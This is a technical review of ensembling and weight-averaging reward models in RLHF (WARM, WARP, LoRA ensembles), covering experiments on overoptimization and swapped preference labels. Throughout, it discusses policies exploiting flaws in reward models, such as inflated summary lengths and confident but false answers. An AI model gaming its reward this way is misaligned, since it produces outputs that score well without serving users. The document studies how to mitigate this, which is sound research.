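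The matrix H depends on the answer, and the argument doesn't guarantee that H is small for answers unlike the training data. An optimized policy tends to produce such answers, so weight averaging and prediction averaging may diverge where the reward model matters most. This difference need not be harmful, and Ramé and colleagues argue that it favours weight averaging when some training labels are wrong.

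### Members that are close but different

If all members had identical weights, the approximation would be exact, but averaging would have no benefit. Members that share a starting point can make different errors only if their weights differ. If the weights move too far apart, the approximation fails, and eventually linear mode connectivity does too. Ramé and colleagues describe this as a delicate trade-off, so they kept the learning rates and dropout within a mild range.

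They compared four ways of obtaining two models to average. One used two checkpoints from a single reward model's training run, after 8,000 and 10,000 steps. This required the least training but worked less well than the others, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar to add much. The other three pairs came from separate runs that differed in data order alone, in learning rate, or in the starting checkpoint, as in Baklava.

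The averaged models from the separate runs were more accurate than their members, and Ramé and colleagues report clearer gains when the members were more diverse. Weight averaging and prediction averaging had nearly the same accuracy throughout, with weight averaging slightly ahead. All of these gains were small, since every member and average had an accuracy between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

Weight averaging also cannot use separate pretraining, the most effective source of diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Separately pretrained members are like the two toy networks with swapped units, so their average is unlikely to work.

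The conflict between connection and diversity also has some theoretical support. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites earlier work proving that two models with no linear connection must be mechanistically dissimilar, meaning that they reach their outputs in different ways. Requiring a connection therefore excludes some of the pairs most likely to make different errors, though not necessarily all of them, because some dissimilar models may still be connected.

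### Results with clean labels

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR, a Reddit summarization dataset with 123,000 posts. Its training summaries came from variants of GPT-3. The preference labels came from PaLM-L, a large Google language model, which generated step-by-step reasoning before choosing the better summary. Each pair was labelled in both orders to avoid favouring whichever summary came first. The reward models were PaLM-XXS models, which are much smaller and belong to the same family.

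The WARM experiments used ten reward models, ranked by their accuracy on 92,000 new pairs of summaries. The summaries came from a range of PaLM policies, some only pretrained, some fine-tuned on good summaries and some already trained with RLHF. WARM with two members averaged the weights of the two most accurate models, WARM with six averaged the top six, and WARM with ten averaged them all.

This selection helps the averages, since adding models from best to worst gave higher accuracy than adding them in random order. But it requires labelled answers from several policies, which a developer may not have. It doesn't give WARM an unfair advantage over a single reward model in these experiments, because that model was the best of the same ten by the same ranking.

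The experiment used two stand-ins for true quality. The first was PaLM-XS, a control reward model that was larger than the members and pretrained separately. It reached 80.1% accuracy on the 92,000 pairs, only about four percentage points above the members, so its scores are a rough guide. The second was PaLM-L, which compared summaries from two policies directly. Because PaLM-L also supplied the training labels, the experiment treats its preferences as the truth and cannot reveal any bias in them.

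#### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-n sampling, the summaries selected by WARM with two members had higher control scores than those selected by either of the two best single reward models or by the average of those two models' predictions. WARM with six members did better still. These results held for n = 8 with summaries from a PaLM policy and for n = 1,000 with those from a T5 policy.

WARM improved the control score only modestly over the best single reward model, by at most about 0.14 points for the PaLM policy and 0.35 for the T5 policy (scores ranged from roughly 3 to 7). PaLM-L judged summaries selected by WARM better than randomly selected ones up to 92.5% of the time, and no other selection method beat six-member WARM in direct comparison.

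The reward model with the second-highest accuracy on a large test set gave better best-of-n results on T5 summaries than the model with the highest. Test accuracy was not enough to identify the best single model, which is one reason a developer might average several models instead of choosing one.

#### Reinforcement learning

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning, where Ramé and colleagues trained PaLM-XS policies with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. The KL divergence in these runs went as high as about 1,000, compared with only 5.9 for best-of-1,000. Every policy's control score eventually fell, so WARM did not eliminate overoptimization. But the score peaked higher and fell later with WARM, and increasing the number of members from two to six strengthened both effects.

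With PaLM-L as the judge, the policy trained for 3,500 steps with six-member WARM beat the starting model 99.8% of the time. Google DeepMind's slides about the method give 98.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward model. Both policies beat the starting model so often that this comparison hardly separates them.

The direct comparison is more informative. The WARM policy won 79.4% of the time against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. The settings may have contributed to this large advantage. Both policies used a KL coefficient of 0.003, but Ramé and colleagues found that a single reward model works best with a stronger penalty than WARM does, so the single-model policy might have done better with its own best coefficient. Stopping it 500 steps earlier may have partly compensated for the weak penalty, since Gao and colleagues found that a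 KL penalty acts much like early stopping.

Using ten members delayed the fall in the control score further than using six, but the peak was no higher. Ramé and colleagues suspect that this was because the four extra members were the least accurate. Another reason may be that six members already provide most of the variance reduction available when errors are correlated. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and weight averaging behaves like prediction averaging, the variance formula for correlated errors gives an error variance of 0.90 with two members, 0.83 with six and 0.82 with ten, compared with 1 for a single model.

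#### The comparison with a full ensemble

These experiments provide little evidence about whether WARM matches a full ensemble. Ramé and colleagues ran prediction averaging with only two members, for computational reasons, while the ensembles of Coste and colleagues and of Eisenstein and colleagues had five. Ramé and colleagues also used only the mean of the members' scores, and did not test the minimum or a penalty on disagreement. Comparing six-member WARM with a two-member ensemble does not separate the effect of the averaging method from the effect of having more members.

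The comparison with two members is fair, but its result is hard to explain. Policies trained on the averaged predictions overoptimized early and reached much lower control scores than policies trained on the averaged weights of the same two reward models. According to the expansion, the two rewards should have been nearly equal, and their accuracies on the test pairs were nearly equal. Perhaps the second-order term becomes important on answers far from the training data, where the policy ends up. Ramé and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which weight averaging suppresses features that only a few members learned. Some of the difference could also be chance, because reinforcement learning results vary from run to run.

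### Limits of a single averaged model

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM cannot combine reward models with different architectures or different pretraining. Models with different architectures don't even have matching parameters to average. An ensemble that averages predictions can combine any models that output a score, including reward models from different companies.

They also point out that an averaged model does not measure disagreement. It gives one score per answer, so a developer cannot take the minimum or subtract a variance penalty. They consider this a minor loss, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that a simple mean usually did about as well as the more cautious rules. But those rules succeeded in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs without a KL penalty, which suggests that the loss can matter more than they think.

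A single score does spare the developer from choosing a rule to combine the members' scores. The developer also doesn't need to centre those scores, because per-prompt offsets hardly affect a ranking by the average. A developer who has saved the members' weights could still run the members on an occasional sample of the policy's answers to check for disagreement, and only that sample would require the full compute of an ensemble.

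The third limit is that weight averaging does not remove errors that all members share. If every member relies mainly on length to judge a summary, Ramé and colleagues expect the averaged model to do the same. The expansion leads to the same conclusion, because the averaged model scores close to the members' mean, which keeps any shared error. WARM therefore has no way to prevent or signal exploits like the doubled summary lengths that Eisenstein and colleagues found with full ensembles.

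### Averaged reward models and averaged policies

WARM averages the weights of reward models to get a better scoring function for training a policy. Researchers also average the weights of policies, sometimes under similar names, but for other purposes. This changes the model that writes the answers, and each policy may have been trained against an ordinary, flawed reward model.

Ramé and others had already used weight averaging in a 2023 method called rewarded soups. They trained several policies on different rewards and interpolated between the policies' weights, which lets a developer choose a compromise between the rewards after training. They aimed to balance competing goals, such as helpfulness and brevity, rather than to correct errors in any one reward.

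WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) followed WARM in 2024. It averages policy weights at three stages of reinforcement learning. It first uses a running average of the policy as the reference point for the KL penalty, then merges several separately trained policies, and finally moves the merged policy part of the way back towards the starting model. The result becomes the starting point for another round. Like WARM, WARP can limit overoptimization, but it does so by constraining the policy instead of improving the reward scores. Developers can use both methods together.

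The distinction between averaging policies and averaging reward models is less clear in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, so Ramé and colleagues regard averaging the weights of DPO policies as equivalent to averaging reward models. They suggest it as a direction for research.

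### Use in released models

Developers have used weight-averaged reward models to train at least two families of released language models. The clearest case is Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's family of open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with improved versions of WARM and WARP. The sources of reward included weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running the model's code, and checks of its answers to mathematics problems.

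Meta used a similar method for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports averaging models from experiments with different data or training settings, both for reward models and for policies. It cites earlier work on weight averaging rather than WARM.

Both cases show that the method is practical in large-scale training. They are weak evidence that it reduces overoptimization, because neither team says how many reward models it averaged or compares the result with that of a single model.

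It is less clear whether Google averaged reward models for its other Gemma releases. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes averaging language models from runs with different settings and using a reward model about ten times the size of the policy, but it does not mention averaging reward models. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training process similar to Gemma 3's but does not name WARM.

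## Weight averaging and wrong preference labels

Ramé and colleagues argue that WARM does more than imitate an ensemble with less compute, because weight averaging resists wrong preference labels and prediction averaging does not. If they are right, WARM would outperform the full ensemble on the data developers usually have, since labelers often disagree. Their evidence is a short theoretical argument and an experiment with randomly swapped labels.

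### Swapping a quarter of the labels

Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on 25% of their TL;DR training pairs, trained reward models on the altered data, and combined two models at a time by each method. They measured accuracy on four sets of pairs. On the swapped training pairs, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. The table gives the approximate range of each of their accuracy graphs for their main pair of models.

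| Pairs | Range of accuracy plotted | Weight averaging compared with prediction averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45% to 49% | Lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4% to 90.2% | Slightly lower |
| Validation pairs from the same source | 76.6% to 77.8% | Equal or higher |
| New summaries from other policies | 70.8% to 71.6% | Higher |

A reward model that had memorized none of the wrong labels would agree with about 23% of them, because it would be right about as often as on the validation pairs. These models agreed with 45% to 49%, so they had memorized many of the wrong labels. Weight averaging reduced the memorization, but by no more than about four points for this pair. Across all the pairs of models tested, the difference between the two methods on any of the four sets ranged from about −6 to +2 points.

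The last row matters most for training a policy. Ramé and colleagues call weight averaging "far better" there, but the whole axis spans only 0.8 percentage points. With 92,000 test pairs, the sampling error is about 0.15 points, so a gap of half a point is probably real. Reward models trained on the original labels scored about 76% on the same test, roughly five points higher than those trained on swapped labels. Choosing weight averaging over prediction averaging recovers at most a sixth of that loss.

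How the members were trained seems to matter more than how they are averaged. Agreement with the swapped labels ranged from about 32% for some pairs of models to 57% for others. If the graphs show the pairs in the same order throughout, the models that memorized least were also among the most accurate on new summaries, at around 72%. A developer with noisy labels might therefore gain more from choosing a learning rate that limits memorization than from changing the averaging method.

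### Optimizing against the noisy reward models

With swapped labels, WARM's advantage in best-of-n sampling grew. Its largest improvement in control score over the best single reward model rose from 0.14 with clean labels to about 0.25 for the PaLM policy, and from 0.35 to about 0.6 for the T5 policy. When PaLM-L compared the T5 summaries directly, no other method beat six-member WARM, and the weakest won about 30% of the time, down from 38% with clean labels.

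For reinforcement learning on the noisy labels, Ramé and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.003 to 0.01. Policies trained with WARM again reached higher control scores than policies trained on either reward model alone or on the averaged predictions of two. But the scores peaked at around 7, while runs on clean labels with the same coefficient reached about 10, so weight averaging did not make up for the bad labels.

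As in the clean-label experiments, only the two-member results compare the averaging methods fairly. Ramé and colleagues again chose members by their accuracy on the 92,000 test pairs, whose labels they had not swapped. A developer with only noisy labels could not do this.

### Why averaging weights could suppress memorized labels

The theoretical argument simplifies one by Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, who wanted to explain why weight averaging often beats prediction averaging on unfamiliar images. It rests on four premises:

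1. An input consists of separate features, orthogonal to one another and nearly free of noise.
2. Each training run either learns a feature completely or misses it, and learns it with probability p.
3. The reward head gives full weight to every feature that the backbone extracts and no weight to the others. This follows from the first two premises if training data are unlimited.
4. There are many runs.

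For a given feature, let fᵢ be 1 if run i learns it and 0 otherwise. The feature affects the score only if the backbone extracts it and the head rewards it, so its weight in run i is fᵢ × fᵢ, which equals fᵢ. Prediction averaging takes the mean of these weights, which over many runs approaches p, the probability that a run learns the feature.

Weight averaging averages the two layers separately. The averaged backbone extracts the feature with strength p and the averaged head rewards it with strength p, so their product in the score is p². Orthogonality ensures that the head's weight for one feature does not respond to any other.

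Suppose a run learns a general feature with probability p = 0.9, and a feature that helps only to memorize some wrong labels with p = 0.2. Prediction averaging weights the general feature 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as heavily as the other. Weight averaging weights it 0.9²/0.2², or about 20 times as heavily. Ramé and colleagues add that, under similar assumptions, weight averaging in a network with L layers would weight each feature by p^L, which would suppress rare features even more.

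These figures need a very large number of runs. With k runs, the averaged weight is the square of the mean of the fᵢ. The expected value of a square is the squared mean plus the variance, and if the runs are independent, the mean of the fᵢ has variance p(1 − p)/k. The expected weight is therefore

p² + p(1 − p)/k.

| Members averaged | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
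| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.120 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.067 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.056 | 14.6 |
| Unlimited | 0.810 | 0.040 | 20.3 |

The ratio of expected weights is 4.5 for prediction averaging, regardless of the number of members. Weight averaging raises it only to 7.1 with two members, the number used in the label-swapping accuracy experiment. A feature that only one of the two runs learned gets a weight of 1/4 under weight averaging and 1/2 under prediction averaging, while a feature that both learned gets a weight of 1 under either method. The theory therefore predicts a modest difference between the methods for two members and a larger one for six, but nobody has compared six-member WARM with a six-member prediction ensemble on noisy labels.

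### How well the premises hold

Real features overlap, and a network can learn one partially, so the first two premises are idealizations. The third premise probably overstates the effect for WARM. The difference between the two methods, p − p² = p(1 − p), is the covariance between extracting a feature and rewarding it across runs. If every run had the same head, this covariance would be zero and the two averages would agree. WARM's members all start from the same probed head, which further training may not change much. Other layers can produce a similar effect, but it should be weaker than in a model where each run learns its head from scratch.

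The argument also depends on different runs memorizing different wrong labels. In WARM, every member trains on the same swapped pairs, and some of these may be easy for any network to memorize. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) tested what happens to examples that all members have seen. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, three times on 3,000 news articles, 1,000 of which were shared by all three runs. They measured memorization with a likelihood ratio that is 1 for the original model and falls as a model memorizes more. Each fine-tuned model scored 0.22 on its own articles. The averaged model scored about 0.66 on the articles that only one member had seen, but 0.24 on the shared ones, so it had forgotten very little of what every member had memorized.

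Training each reward model on a different part of the data should therefore help weight averaging reduce the memorization of wrong labels. But each model would then learn from fewer pairs, and Coste and colleagues trained every model on the full dataset because using less data made the reward models worse.

#### Rare features and shared biases

The formula does not depend on whether a feature is correct. If only a fifth of runs learn that a medical answer should mention a dangerous drug interaction, weight averaging suppresses that feature as much as it would a memorized error. The lower accuracy on correctly labelled training pairs may partly reflect such losses, although some of what is lost is probably harmless memorization.

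A bias that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight, so its influence can grow relative to correct features that fewer runs learn. Prediction averaging gives it twice the weight of a correct feature that half the runs learn, and weight averaging with many members gives it four times the weight.

Zaman and colleagues found this pattern in text classifiers. They planted shortcuts in movie reviews, such as a special token that indicated the label, and trained six copies of the language model BERT, each with a different shortcut. The averaged model followed the shortcuts at close to chance level and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual models did. When two models shared one shortcut, their average kept it and mostly lost the others. This supports the idea that weight averaging preserves what members share, but the study compared the averaged model with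 the individual models and a model trained on all the data, not with prediction averaging.

Lin and colleagues derive formulas that do compare the two methods. They consider two models that each learn nᵥ reliable features and nₛ unreliable ones, where each unreliable feature has probability q of losing its link to the answer on new data. If the models share v reliable and s unreliable features, accuracy on new data increases with a number t:

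prediction averaging: t = [2(1 − q)nₛ + 2nᵥ] / √(2nₛ + 2s)

weight averaging: t = [2(1 − q)(nₛ + s) + 2(nᵥ + v)] / √(2nₛ + 14s).

When each model has two reliable and three unreliable features and q = 0.9, a single model has t = 1.33. For the averages, t depends on which features the models share.

| Features the two models share | t, prediction averaging | t, weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Both reliable features only | 1.88 | 3.51 |
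| All features | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All three unreliable features only | 1.33 | 0.75 |

In the last case, weight averaging is worse than using one model. The unreliable features keep their full weight, while each reliable feature falls to a quarter of its weight because only one model learned it. Weight averaging therefore helps when the features shared across runs are more reliable than those that aren't. This is plausible when labels are swapped at random, but much less so when labelers repeatedly make the same mistake.

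### Random swaps and systematic errors

A random swap doesn't change which answer most labels favour. If 90% of labelers would prefer answer A to answer B, randomly swapping 25% of the labels lowers the expected share favouring A to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The Bradley-Terry score difference shrinks from 2.20 to 0.85, but A still scores higher. A reward model with unlimited data would therefore learn the correct ranking despite the noise. In practice, data is limited, so the model can memorize individual wrong labels. Weight averaging is designed to reduce this kind of error.

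Systematic errors change the ranking itself. If hurried labelers usually choose the longer answer, the reward model can fit their mistakes with one simple feature that every run will learn. More data makes that feature easier to learn, and neither weight averaging nor prediction averaging removes it. Ramé and colleagues list length, bullet points and politeness as criteria that labelers fall back on, so the errors in their motivating example are partly systematic, but their experiment tests only random errors.

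Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, provide evidence that such features recur from run to run. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each of two human preference datasets. For each preference pair, they averaged the predicted probability of the human choice over the runs that trained on the pair and compared this with the average over the runs that did not. An error that appeared in only one run would have little effect on these averages.

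In one dataset, the answers came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of particular ones. They did much worse on unseen pairs when the labeler had rejected an answer from a generally popular model. In the other dataset, the reward models performed poorly on unseen pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models relied too heavily on length and on whether an answer complied with the request. Averaging these runs would probably preserve these biases.

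Recent work on noisy preferences has started to use more realistic errors. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes errors more likely when two candidates are close in strength, as they are for human labelers. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticizes the assumption that every pair has the same error rate and estimates a separate rate for each from the answers' lengths and the model's confidence. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests both random label swaps and length-dependent swaps that create a bias towards short answers, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares random errors with errors that depend on the answers' features. All four change how a model learns from preference pairs. The same tests would be useful for WARM, and the length-dependent swaps would be the hardest, since every model being averaged could learn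 the bias.

### Full ensembles trained on noisy labels

Coste and colleagues also mislabelled 25% of their training pairs, and their results seem to contradict the claim that ensembles don't help with label noise. In best-of-n sampling, their ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model, compared with about 30% when the labels were clean. The benefits were similar in a further test with 35% wrong labels.

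The 75% figure overstates the effect of noise, partly because such percentages rise when the single model does badly. In direct comparisons with single reward models of 44 million parameters, the variance-penalized ensemble won 57.2% of the time with clean labels and 58.2% with noisy ones. Ensembles of 1.3-billion-parameter models won 72% to 74% of the time with noisy labels.

The two findings are compatible because prediction averaging can do worse than weight averaging and still do much better than no averaging. Ramé and colleagues compared weight averaging with prediction averaging, mainly by the accuracy of the resulting reward models. Coste and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single reward model, by the quality of the answers each selected or trained a policy to write.

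In the toy model, a feature with p = 0.2 has an expected weight of 0.2 both in a single run and in the average of five runs' predictions, so prediction averaging doesn't reduce its expected influence. But the weight in a single run is either 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.16, and averaging five independent runs cuts the variance to 0.032. An answer that exploits an error memorized by only one of the five runs gains a fifth as much reward from the average as from that run alone.

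Coste and colleagues also tested rules for combining ensemble scores that Ramé and colleagues did not. With noisy labels, best-of-n sampling still led to overoptimization under the mean, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. In PPO, the mean worked best with a KL coefficient of 0.1, ten times the best value for the other two rules. The claim that ensembles fail to resist label noise therefore applies more to the mean than to ensembles in general.

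The cautious rules work here because noisy labels make the ensemble members disagree. Variance among the members started much higher with noisy labels than with clean ones. During PPO, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value under the mean but rose by only about 20% under the variance penalty.

Suppose one of five otherwise identical ensemble members has memorized a wrong label and scores a bad answer one point too high. The mean rises by 0.2 and the weight-averaged score in the toy model rises by 0.04, while the minimum does not change. If that member instead scores a good answer one point too low, the mean falls by 0.2, the weight-averaged score by 0.04 and the minimum by the full point. Weight averaging reduces both kinds of error but cannot eliminate either.

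### Later work on merging and filtering

Most studies of merged models since WARM have not altered the preference labels. *Merge and Guide* (2025) merges value models, which estimate future reward while a language model is writing. It reports that merging gives nearly the same balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as averaging the models' predictions. On another pair of goals, one merged model did better than the ensemble. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) train several expert layers inside one reward model and then merge them. In their PPO runs, the merged model generally led to higher gold scores than three-member WARM or four-member ensembles. Their human preference data surely contain some wrong labels, but they did not vary the share of wrong labels, so the result doesn't show which method handles noise best.

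Another approach is to remove wrong labels during training. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) trains two reward models together, each on the pairs where the other has the lowest loss. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after training on a curated dataset with some labels randomly swapped.

| Labels swapped | Ordinary reward model | Two models filtering for each other |
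|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| 20% | 69.4% | 78.8% |
| 40% | 60.6% | 69.4% |

A gain of nine points is far larger than the difference between weight averaging and prediction averaging, which is a fraction of a point, although the data and tests differ. The method keeps only the better of the two reward models, so scoring an answer takes a single pass, as with WARM. But the amount of filtering depends on an estimate of the noise rate, which requires some relabelled pairs. Filtering by loss is also unlikely to remove systematic errors, because a reward model that has learned the labelers' bias will have a low loss on labels that reflect that bias.

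## Separate low-rank adapters on one shared model

Low-rank adapters give each ensemble member its own small matrices on one shared, frozen model. The members still produce separate scores, so a developer can take the minimum or penalize disagreement, which isn't possible once weight averaging has merged them into one model. The whole ensemble needs little more memory than a single reward model. However, the members share nearly all their parameters, so they may also share most of their errors.

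### The low-rank update

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation as a way to fine-tune very large language models with less memory. They freeze a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and train a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

h = W₀x + (α/r)·BAx.

Here x is the layer's input, h is its output, and α is a constant that scales the correction. The matrix A compresses the input to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands these back to the full width. If W₀ has d rows and p columns, the correction has r(d + p) parameters instead of d·p. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as typical. With these values, the correction has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many.

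Suppose the backbone has M parameters, a reward head has L, and one member's full set of adapter matrices has P. A full ensemble of k members has k(M + L) parameters, and an adapter ensemble has M + k(L + P). A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers of width 4,096, so rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices per layer add about 4.2 million parameters per member. At two bytes per parameter, five such members need about 14 gigabytes, almost all of it for the shared backbone, while five complete models need about 70 gigabytes.

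Training needs less memory too, because the usual optimizer, Adam, stores two running averages for every parameter it trains. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes and made training about 25% faster.

### Less memory, but as many passes

The members share weights but must do most of their computation separately. In the first adapted layer, the product W₀x is the same for every member and could be computed once. Each member then adds its own correction, so the next layer's frozen weights must be multiplied by a different input for each member. Five members therefore need five passes through the model for each answer, as many as a full ensemble.

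Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, measured the savings for a 16-member ensemble of image classifiers. The adapter ensemble had about one-fourteenth as many parameters as a full ensemble, used one-ninth of the memory when making predictions, and processed single images over 5 times faster. Training took about as long for both. The speed-up at prediction probably comes from running all the members as one batch, which uses the hardware more fully when there is only one image. It should shrink when there are enough images per batch to use the hardware fully anyway.

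Hu and colleagues note that a developer can add BA to W₀ before using the model, which removes the adapter's small extra computation. This suits a single adapted model, but an ensemble would then need a full matrix for each member or have to swap corrections in and out. An ensemble can instead keep the adapters separate and run k copies of each answer through the model, each with a different adapter. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) describes software that trains many adapters in parallel this way, computing all their corrections in a single batched multiplication.

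Only adapters near the end of the network avoid the repeated passes. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) puts adapters on just the output layer of a language model, so the backbone runs once for all members. Sixteen members added 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to the memory. A reward model's output layer produces a single number, so an adapter on it would amount to another reward head.

### Members that start as the same function

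Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially computes the same thing as the frozen model. Every ensemble member therefore starts with the same features for each answer, even if their A matrices differ, and any initial difference in scores comes from the reward heads.

The random matrices take effect at the first training step. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix and η the learning rate, and leave out the constant α/r. Full fine-tuning by plain gradient descent would change the weights by −ηG. With an adapter, the gradient for A is BᵀG, which is zero because B is zero, and the gradient for B is GAᵀ. The first step therefore gives B = −ηGAᵀ, and the weights change by

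BA = −ηG·AᵀA.

This is the full fine-tuning step restricted to the r input directions that A picks out. Members with different A matrices receive different parts of the same step.

To see why this could help, suppose the input has two features, one for a confident tone and one for factual accuracy, and the accurate answers in the training pairs are also the confident ones. A member with A = (1, 0) can learn only from tone, and a member with A = (0, 1) only from accuracy, yet both fit the training data equally well. The first member scores a confident but false answer highly and the second does not, so their disagreement shows that the score is unreliable.

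Real adapters have higher ranks and many layers, so each member can learn most of what the others learn. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that random initialization and data order both make members differ, and that each additional member helps less than the one before. It measured accuracy and calibration in language models but did not optimize anything against the ensemble.

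### Three adapters on a tuned reward model

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared adapters with a full ensemble and with several linear heads on one shared model. Each ensemble had three members. They used AlpacaFarm, a public set of models and preference data for RLHF experiments, and built both policy and reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model already trained to follow instructions.

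Adapters alone did not work well. The starting model had never learned to predict rewards, and training only small corrections to it was not enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues therefore trained the adapter ensemble in two phases:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model with three linear heads, using AlpacaFarm's noisy preference data.
2. They froze the model, gave each member its own adapter, and trained the adapters and heads on AlpacaFarm's human preference data.

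The first phase probably matters for diversity as well as accuracy. All three members inherit any error the backbone learns in that phase. Averaging can't reduce this shared error, and the adapters can remove it only if the human data contradict it.

GPT-4 compared answers selected by best-of-n sampling, for n = 50, 100 and 200, with those of a GPT-3 baseline. All three ensembles did better than a single reward model, but the linear heads gained less than the full ensemble and the adapters. These results, averaged over ten random seeds, are direct evidence that adapters can match a full ensemble of three. The optimization was mild, though, with a KL divergence of only about 4.3 even at n = 200.

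PPO optimizes harder, and there the comparison is incomplete. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say they could not run the full ensemble because it would have meant loading several reward models during training. Among the methods they could run, the adapters had the highest win rate. They also tested the final PPO policies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations:

| Row in their results | First turn | Second turn | Average |
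|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of single reward models | 4.70 ± 0.12 | 3.63 ± 0.22 | 4.16 ± 0.14 |
| Linear heads | 4.73 ± 0.22 | 3.67 ± 0.19 | 4.20 ± 0.10 |
| Adapters | 4.86 ± 0.09 | 3.84 ± 0.21 | 4.35 ± 0.12 |

The first row is labeled as the full ensemble, which the researchers could not run under PPO. It may refer to a policy trained on one reward model, or to answers chosen by best-of-n. Without knowing which, readers can't take the row as evidence that adapters beat a full ensemble.

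The differences are also small. If the ranges are standard errors, as in the paper's graphs, the adapters' leads of 0.15 over the linear heads and 0.19 over the first row are each about one standard error of the difference. Some of the adapter ensemble's advantage may also come from the order of the data, because it finished its two-phase training on human labels alone.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean score, but this made no significant difference for adapters or heads. There may have been little overoptimization for a penalty to prevent, or the members' disagreement may have predicted their errors poorly. They did not measure disagreement, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

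### Pushing the adapters apart

In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed UP-RLHF, a method that penalizes answers on which the adapters disagree. They found that randomly initialized adapters gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the adapters were too alike. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the adapters' A matrices.

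For each adapted layer, they stack the members' A matrices on top of one another. If all N members have the same A, the stack has no more independent rows than a single member, and its rank is r. If all the rows are independent, its rank is N·r. Rank itself is hard to optimize because it changes in jumps, so Zhai and colleagues use a smooth substitute, the nuclear norm. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts along each of its main directions. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, because training could otherwise raise the nuclear norm just by making the weights larger. Training maximizes

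Σ log σ( r̄(x, y⁺) − r̄(x, y⁻) ) + λ · average over layers of ‖A‖\* / ‖A‖_F,

where r̄ is the mean of the members' scores, ‖A‖\* is the nuclear norm of the stack, ‖A‖_F is its Frobenius norm, and λ sets the strength of the diversity term.

The simplest case has two members of rank 1, each with a single row of length 1. The Frobenius norm is √2 whatever the angle between the rows.

| Angle between the rows | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Ratio |
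|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (identical) | 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 60° | 1.22 and 0.71 | 1.93 | 1.37 |
| 90° (orthogonal) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

The ratio rises from 1 to √2 as the rows go from identical to orthogonal. For five members of rank 8, the ratio would be √8 ≈ 2.83 if all five shared one A with orthogonal rows of equal length, and √40 ≈ 6.32 if all 40 rows were orthogonal.

Computing singular values takes time at every training step, which Zhai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

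### Different matrices and different errors

A high ratio does not guarantee that the members make different errors, because the diversity term depends only on A, not on B. Random rows of 4,096 numbers are nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/64, so five random rank-8 matrices of that width start training within about 0.2% of the maximum ratio. But B is zero at that point, so all five members compute identical features.

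The same arithmetic suggests that the term can do little to push random A matrices further apart. It can keep them from becoming alike during training, but Zhai and colleagues do not report how much the ratio falls without the term, so it is hard to say how much this contributes to the benefit.

Even when B is not zero, orthogonal rows can lead to the same mistake. If the two features in the earlier example are the number of words and the number of bullet points, one member learns to reward long answers and the other lists. A policy that writes long lists exploits both members. The two features usually occur together, even though the rows of A are orthogonal.

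Experiments with BatchEnsemble, a related method, gave similar results. BatchEnsemble gives each member small vectors that rescale the rows and columns of shared weight matrices. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tried orthogonal starting values and an orthogonality penalty for these vectors, and neither did better than starting with random signs.

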